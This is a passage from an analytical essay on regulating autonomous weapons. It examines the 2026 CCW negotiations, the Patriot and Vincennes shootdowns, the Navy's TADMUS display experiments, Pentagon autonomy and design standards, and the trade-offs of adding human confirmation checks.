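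The Patriot evidence mainly supports the ICRC's restrictions. Patriot fires at aircraft and missiles and followed fixed rules, so it probably would not fall under either prohibition. But limits on when crews could use automatic mode might have prevented the shootdowns. A commander could, for example, have kept batteries in semi-automatic mode until another sensor had detected a launch from Iraq. That would have reduced the risk without requiring operators to be more vigilant, though it might also have delayed their response to a real missile by seconds.

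### The talks in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its five protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and a protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth. The members decide by consensus, so a few governments can block an agreement that most members want.

In 2023, a group of government experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit an autonomous weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its use, and that operators should get appropriate training and instructions. Later that year, the member states told the group to work until 2026, but only to consider the elements of a possible instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* criticized the states for not agreeing "to actually negotiate anything."

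The group's chair circulated a draft in December 2025. The discussion used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control," a compromise that lets the amount of control vary with the situation. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors the talks, reported that some participants at a meeting early in 2026 noted that the draft left out earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. Traceability matters for the design explanation because investigators need to reconstruct why a system selected its target. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems and those that did not allow meaningful or context-appropriate control.

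Support for turning the draft into a treaty grew quickly. By November 2025, 46 states considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?*. By the end of a session in March, more than 70 did, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, their chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting. The report sets out elements for an instrument but, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), does not settle the instrument's legal form.

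The convention's Review Conference, held every five years, ran from November 16, 2026, until early on November 21. Human Rights Watch and its partners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Instead, the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. More than 100 states wanted a treaty, but LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks and that the United States also opposed binding rules.

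Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC said that governments had missed an opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts now have to write an instrument instead of only considering its parts, but they could end up with a voluntary list of good practices. Such a list would be close to regulating interfaces and training without a ban, and governments would not be obliged to follow it.

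Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had pointed out that states had another procedural option if they could not reach consensus. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, so there may be enough support to act elsewhere. Governments negotiated the treaties on antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions outside the convention for similar reasons. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, and if they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind some of the main developers.

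### Supervision at combat speed

How much a better interface can help depends largely on how much time the operator has. A French manufacturer added a thermal camera to Finland's Crotale systems, and a manager at the company said operators could use it to tell a Finnish aircraft from a Russian one. If this is true, the camera gives them the kind of independent check that the Patriot crews lacked. But it would be little use to an operator who had six seconds to find the target on a second screen and decide what it was.

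People can control the fastest weapons only beforehand, by deciding where and when to switch on the automatic mode. Some supporters of regulation would count this as meaningful control. Bode and Watts agree that limits on where and when a weapon is used matter, but they consider the operator's role at the moment of use decisive, because limits can fail. For example, Aegis's long-range radar was supposed to give officers more time to judge a target, but the Vincennes was so close to an airfield that its officers lost this advantage.

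Supporters and opponents of a ban each have a point, but about different situations. A captain who turns on an automatic gun knows roughly what it may hit in empty ocean but not in a busy strait, however carefully the controls are set. For weapons that give a crew a minute or more to decide, nobody knows how reliable supervision could become, because there are no published tests of thoroughly trained crews on a well-designed system. Armies could run such tests, giving crews 10, 30 and 60 seconds to decide. Until they do, the argument is partly about who should bear the burden of proof.

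### What an inspector could check

Vague rules about human control have already failed once. Bode and Watts describe a 1987 American law that allows ballistic missile defenses such as Patriot to use lethal force only after an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority." Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined the similar requirement for "positive human control." Officials insisted they had met it even when there was little more than "a warm body" at the console. The 1987 law was in force when Patriots shot down both aircraft in 2003.

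A treaty could use a more measurable test, such as the share of false targets that trained crews reject in a simulator. But governments would be reluctant to publish the results or let foreign inspectors see how a system classifies aircraft. An enemy who knew which speeds and altitudes the system classified as friendly could imitate them.

A ban on autonomy is also hard to verify, so verification gives opponents of a ban no argument for interface rules. A Patriot in automatic mode looks the same from outside as one in semi-automatic mode, and a crew can switch between them. Governments can also define autonomy so narrowly that a ban changes nothing. British doctrine reserved the word for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction," which no existing weapon could do. A House of Lords committee recommended that the government bring its definition into line with other countries'.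 Manufacturers, by contrast, have an incentive to emphasize autonomy when they are selling. Thales, which makes the Goalkeeper, advertises that the gun automatically performs the entire process "from surveillance and detection to destruction."

Compliance with a ban is easier to check after an attack. Investigators used the Vincennes's tapes to establish what the consoles had shown, even though the crew remembered something else. A treaty could require every autonomous weapon to keep such recordings. Outsiders would still need access to the recordings, which the state that fired would usually control.

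### Objections that do not depend on error

Better design would address only some of the objections to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch and its partners warn of indiscriminate attacks and of algorithmic bias, where a system might misidentify some groups of people more often than others. Engineers could in principle measure and reduce both. The organizations also worry that nobody would be held responsible for unlawful killings, which is the responsibility gap that Sparrow described.

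Other objections would remain even if the weapons never made a mistake. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called machines that kill without human supervision "morally repugnant." On this view, a person should decide whether to kill another person, however accurate the machine is. A critic might reply that artillery crews do not know exactly whom their shells will hit either. Supporters of a ban can answer that the crew chooses the place and time, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon may know neither. The moral objection is strongest for weapons that target people and much weaker for a gun that shoots down missiles, so it supports the ICRC's two-tier division.

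Better design could even strengthen one of the objections. The UN human rights office has warned that unless states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals could get them. A cheap weapon that reliably found its targets without a skilled operator would be more useful to such groups than one that often missed.

A ban on autonomous weapons would also leave out many systems that can induce the same errors. Israel's military has reportedly used two programs, Lavender and The Gospel, to suggest people and places to attack in Gaza. Prompt Media points out that these are not autonomous weapons, because they help people identify targets but don't attack them. But it also reports that campaigners worry operators may come to approve a computer's recommendations automatically. Rules on interfaces and training could cover both autonomous weapons and programs like these.

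## What follows for the design and purchase of weapons

Armies will keep buying weapons that a person has to supervise, whatever governments agree in Geneva. If design made the earlier mistakes likely, a buyer should be able to specify what a better design would do and check whether a weapon does it.

### Five requirements

| Requirement | Error it addresses | Possible design |
|---|---|---|
| Show the mode where the operator is already looking | The Patriot tactical director apparently overlooked that the batteries were in automatic mode | The screen states what happens next, such as "will fire unless stopped" |
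| Show trends as well as values | The Vincennes crew reported a climbing airliner as descending | An arrow beside the altitude |
| State how uncertain a classification is | Patriot crews accepted false missile labels | Each label comes with the evidence for and against it |
| Let operators alter an engagement without stopping it | Commanders had no convenient way to add a check to Patriot's automatic mode | A crew can hold one track for approval while the rest stay automatic |
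| Give each command one meaning | An order to ready the launchers fired a missile | "Ready" never launches anything, and firing takes a separate command |

The first and last rows address the same accident, but the remedy in the last row is stronger. A mode display helps only an operator who looks at it and remembers what the mode does. If "ready" never fires a missile, the director's order is harmless even if he has forgotten the mode.

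Uncertainty is the hardest of the five to display. A single percentage could mislead, because the share of "hostile" labels that are wrong depends on how many enemies are in the area, and the computer may not have that figure. It can still show the reasons for the label, such as a steep descent or a missing IFF reply, and whether a second report came from a radar that the first radar could not have interfered with.

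The fourth requirement comes from Hawley, who calls the points where people can take a second look "decision leverage points." Patriot's commanders improvised one in 2003 by putting the launchers on standby, with fatal results. If the designers had planned for a second look, they could have tested it before crews relied on it.

American courts protect a contractor that builds what the government ordered, so these requirements have to be in the order.

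### The Navy's experimental displays

After the Vincennes shootdown, the Navy set up a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) described the program's experimental displays and a test of them.

Morrison and colleagues first watched experienced officers use existing displays in simulated missions near a coast. The officers confused track numbers, recalling track 7003 as 7033, for example. They remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and some kept their first judgment of a threat regardless of what they learned later. Investigators attributed very similar mistakes to the Vincennes crew. Because different people made them here, these observations are probably the best evidence that the crew's errors could recur. But the researchers did not report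 how often the mistakes happened, so the observations support only the weak form of the claim, that the displays made error more likely.

The prototype used data the ship already had and left the decisions to the officers. One panel plotted an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship and replayed that history each time an officer selected the aircraft, so nobody had to remember earlier readings. Another showed which responses the ship's orders called for, when to make them, and which the crew had already made. A third listed the evidence for and against the current assessment and the assumptions it depended on. An officer who thought an aircraft was hostile might see that he was assuming it carried a weapon, and send a friendly plane to look. A later version added an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

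The experiment used eight expert teams, each built around a commanding officer and a tactical action officer. Each team ran two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added, and the researchers varied the order. The scenarios simulated peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous aircraft and little time.

| Measure | Result with the prototype |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified | Significantly more early and midway through a scenario, no difference late |
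| Timely defensive action against imminent threats | Significantly more likely |
| Warning aircraft or illuminating them with radar | No difference |
| Messages exchanging sensor data | Significantly fewer |
| Share of messages about critical contacts | No significant difference |
| Officers' rating of usefulness | 5.97 out of 7 |

The drop in messages matters because the Vincennes's officers had relied on an overloaded voice circuit. The prototype also seems to have made officers more exact about which aircraft they meant. Their teams asked for clarification of ambiguous orders somewhat more often, but that difference was not statistically significant.

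However, the reported results do not include how often teams fired at harmless aircraft, which a buyer worried about another Flight 655 would most want to know. Taking more defensive action against real threats is a different skill from holding fire when the aircraft is an airliner. The officers thought the evidence panel would help prevent mistaken attacks, but spent more time looking at other panels. The experiment also compared the old displays alone with the old and new displays together, so it could not separate the effects of the individual panels.

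The scoring of defensive actions is also open to doubt. The researchers used a modified version of an earlier index, and Johnston, Paris and Smith report in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that getting raters to agree on that index had been a major challenge. In June 1999, Johnston and colleagues were revising the index for a larger experiment, which would compare eight six-person teams using a standard simulator with eight that also had the prototype and about five and a half hours of training. Four teams had finished by then. Any improvement in that comparison could come from the displays, the training or both, and a navy deciding what to buy needs to know which. Five earlier teams had used the prototype without the training, which offered a limited way to find out.

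Other researchers continued the work on displays. Schmorrow's *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* tested how easily people could use the prototype and recommended corrections. Liebhaber and Feher's *Air Threat Assessment* studied how Navy crews judge whether an aircraft is dangerous and proposed guidelines for a display to help them.

### Patriot after the war

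The Army changed Patriot's software, command arrangements and training after 2003. The poorly trained unit that Hawley's colleagues watched after the war was testing the software package Post-Deployment Build 6. It was also trying out a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion command post, which Hawley compared to an Aegis cruiser's combat information center. If the trial succeeded, the center would decide whether to fire, instead of the crew in each battery's control van, because the Army had come to doubt that two people in a van could do the job.

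The center might give officers a wider picture of the airspace than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had. But the Vincennes also had a combat information center, and a wrong identification spread through it within minutes, so the new arrangement needed a demanding test.

When the new software was tested, the testers rescripted events to work around what the soldiers could not do. Hawley called this a "hollow test," a term he borrowed from government auditors. Such a test meets the requirement to hold one, but people learn little about the system from it. The Army's evaluators concluded that the software demanded more of operators than its training standard provided. According to Hawley, the request to release the software still mostly ignored the crews' mistakes and their inadequate training.

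In 2007 Hawley expected the Army to revise its training to emphasize practice in judgment over drills. In 2017 he wrote that the Army had mostly added to or modified older courses, and that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests. The Air Force still had to authorize any Patriot launch. Hawley was partly judging the Army by whether it had taken his own advice, and his account doesn't cover software fielded since 2017. But it does cover 14 years in which the Army knew about the problem and had official reports explaining it.

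### Feedback that arrives too late

Hawley blames much of this on what he calls the "irreversible waterfall." The Pentagon writes detailed requirements, a contractor builds to them, and soldiers try the nearly finished weapon in formal tests. By then the basic design is too expensive to change. Managers whose superiors judge them on budget and schedule have little reason to reconsider it.

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding centers his explanation on late feedback from users. He argues that it makes accidents more likely because designers then produce confusing interfaces, miss hazards that only users would notice, and cannot afford to correct the hazards that users do report.

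Ding's most striking evidence comes from Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system. Jaffe said that in the mid-1970s he had argued for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, and had ended up screaming at his boss about it. His managers objected that the screen had little room, that officers might get too much information, and that the radar beam's vertical width could make the calculation unreliable. His supervisor also said the Navy had never asked for one. According to Jaffe, the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours, and sent senior officers who had not operated such systems.

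If Jaffe's memory is right, someone predicted part of the Vincennes problem more than a decade before it happened. But he recalled the argument in 2023, long after the shootdown had made it look prophetic, and the managers' technical objections may have been reasonable at the time. A General Accounting Office report is less open to hindsight because its auditors finished their interviews in March 1988, before the shootdown. They found that crews in Aegis tests could guess the direction, timing and type of the simulated attacks, so the tests could show little about how a crew would handle an unexpected airliner.

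To support his wider argument, Ding would need to compare the waterfall process with a different one. By his own account, most military software came from the waterfall process, so its use for the software in these accidents doesn't show that it causes accidents. He offers one case for comparison, a planning program from Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that works closely with users. The Air Force used the program to schedule flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. When the number of flights overloaded it, the team made several fixes within 12 hours.

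That is impressive, but a scheduling program can fail for a few hours without causing any deaths. Quick changes to a weapon carry their own risks. At Dhahran, for example, an incomplete update made the clock error dangerous. Operators can also make mistakes when an update changes a mode they have learned. It would be safer to revise the interface many times on a simulator, with real crews, before anyone finalizes the requirements. The TADMUS researchers did something similar when they dropped a panel that officers disliked and redesigned others.

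Hawley warns, however, that the opinions of operators new to a system cannot replace measurements of their performance, because these operators "don't know what they don't know." He found that Patriot's human-factors assessments had relied heavily for years on questionnaires and on checks of controls, displays and symbols, even as automation turned the operators into supervisors.

When assessors did find a human problem, others often dismissed it as a training issue to fix later. Program managers had to submit a plan for correcting equipment faults, and the Army's independent evaluator monitored their progress. The evaluator could tell the training commands about a training fault but could not order them to act, so nobody had to solve a problem once it was labeled a training issue. Hawley says most problems labeled this way were never addressed.

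The short crew assignments that Hawley criticized also leave the Army with fewer people who know the equipment well enough to tell designers what is wrong with it.

### What the current rules require

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. The directive also calls for realistic testing and suitable training.

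The directive's aims are sensible, but an evaluator could arguably have approved the 2003 Patriot's interface on every point. Trained operators understood the automatic mode and had a procedure for switching it off. The directive sets no standard for how many operators must notice a false track, or how quickly.

The military standard on human engineering, MIL-STD-1472, covers matters such as controls, displays and symbols. An inspector can measure the size of a button or the contrast of a label, but a console could pass every such check and still give its operator an impossible job. Even a clear standard may not prevent a bad design. According to *Machine Failing*, the touchscreen controls on the destroyer John S. McCain conflicted with Pentagon standards, and the Navy modernized the ship's navigation system without consulting its own human-factors experts.

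MIL-STD-882, on system safety, ranks the ways to deal with a hazard. Engineers should first try to eliminate it through design, then reduce it by changing the design, then add safety devices, then add warnings, and rely on procedures and training last. Patriot's developers skipped most of the earlier remedies when they left operators to catch misclassified aircraft. An auditor could check whether a contractor had considered the remedies in order, but unless someone had measured how often operators err, the auditor would have to trust the contractor's estimate.

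A purchase contract could require testers to measure how often crews accept false tracks. Suppose a buyer wants to be 95 percent confident that crews accept fewer than 1 percent of them. If the trials are independent, crews would have to reject 299 false tracks in a row, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Thirty crews could do this with about ten false tracks each. But ten false tracks in a short session would make any crew suspicious, so testers would have to spread them over weeks of ordinary training. They would also need to include real attacks, because otherwise a crew could pass by never firing.

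### The cost of another check

Some of the five requirements do not slow the crew during an attack. An officer reads an arrow faster than he compares two altitudes, and the TADMUS teams responded to threats sooner with better displays. A separate command to fire does take time. At the speed the General Accounting Office gives for a Scud, the missile comes more than eight kilometers closer during a five-second confirmation.

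Whether that delay is worth it depends on how many interceptions it costs. In 2003, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles and killed three allied airmen by mistake. A check that prevented both shootdowns would have saved lives overall if

3 > 9 × (share of interceptions lost) × (deaths per missile that gets through)

If each missile that got through had killed 28 people, as the one at Dhahran did, the check would have been worth it only if it prevented fewer than about 1.2 percent of interceptions. If each had killed one person, the limit would have been a third. If the check had saved an airliner carrying 290 people instead of the two jets, it would have been worth it even if all nine missiles had got through and each had killed 28. A confirmation step that saves lives near a busy airport can therefore cause more deaths than it prevents at a base under missile attack.

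The Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot shot, a very slow process. Hawley wrote that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for such approval, and he thought it lucky that no more of them came during the war.

Distrust can also cause deaths. In 1987, the frigate Stark did not fire at the Iraqi aircraft that attacked it or at the missiles that hit it. If displays mark every label as uncertain, crews could learn to hesitate or to ignore the markings. Designers could limit the delay by asking for confirmation only when a track might be an aircraft, for example because it is flying at an altitude that aircraft use. That rule would have covered the Tornado, which was below 18,000 feet. It might have missed the false track that led to the F/A-18 shootdown, because radar interference can make a false target appear higher than the aircraft that caused it.
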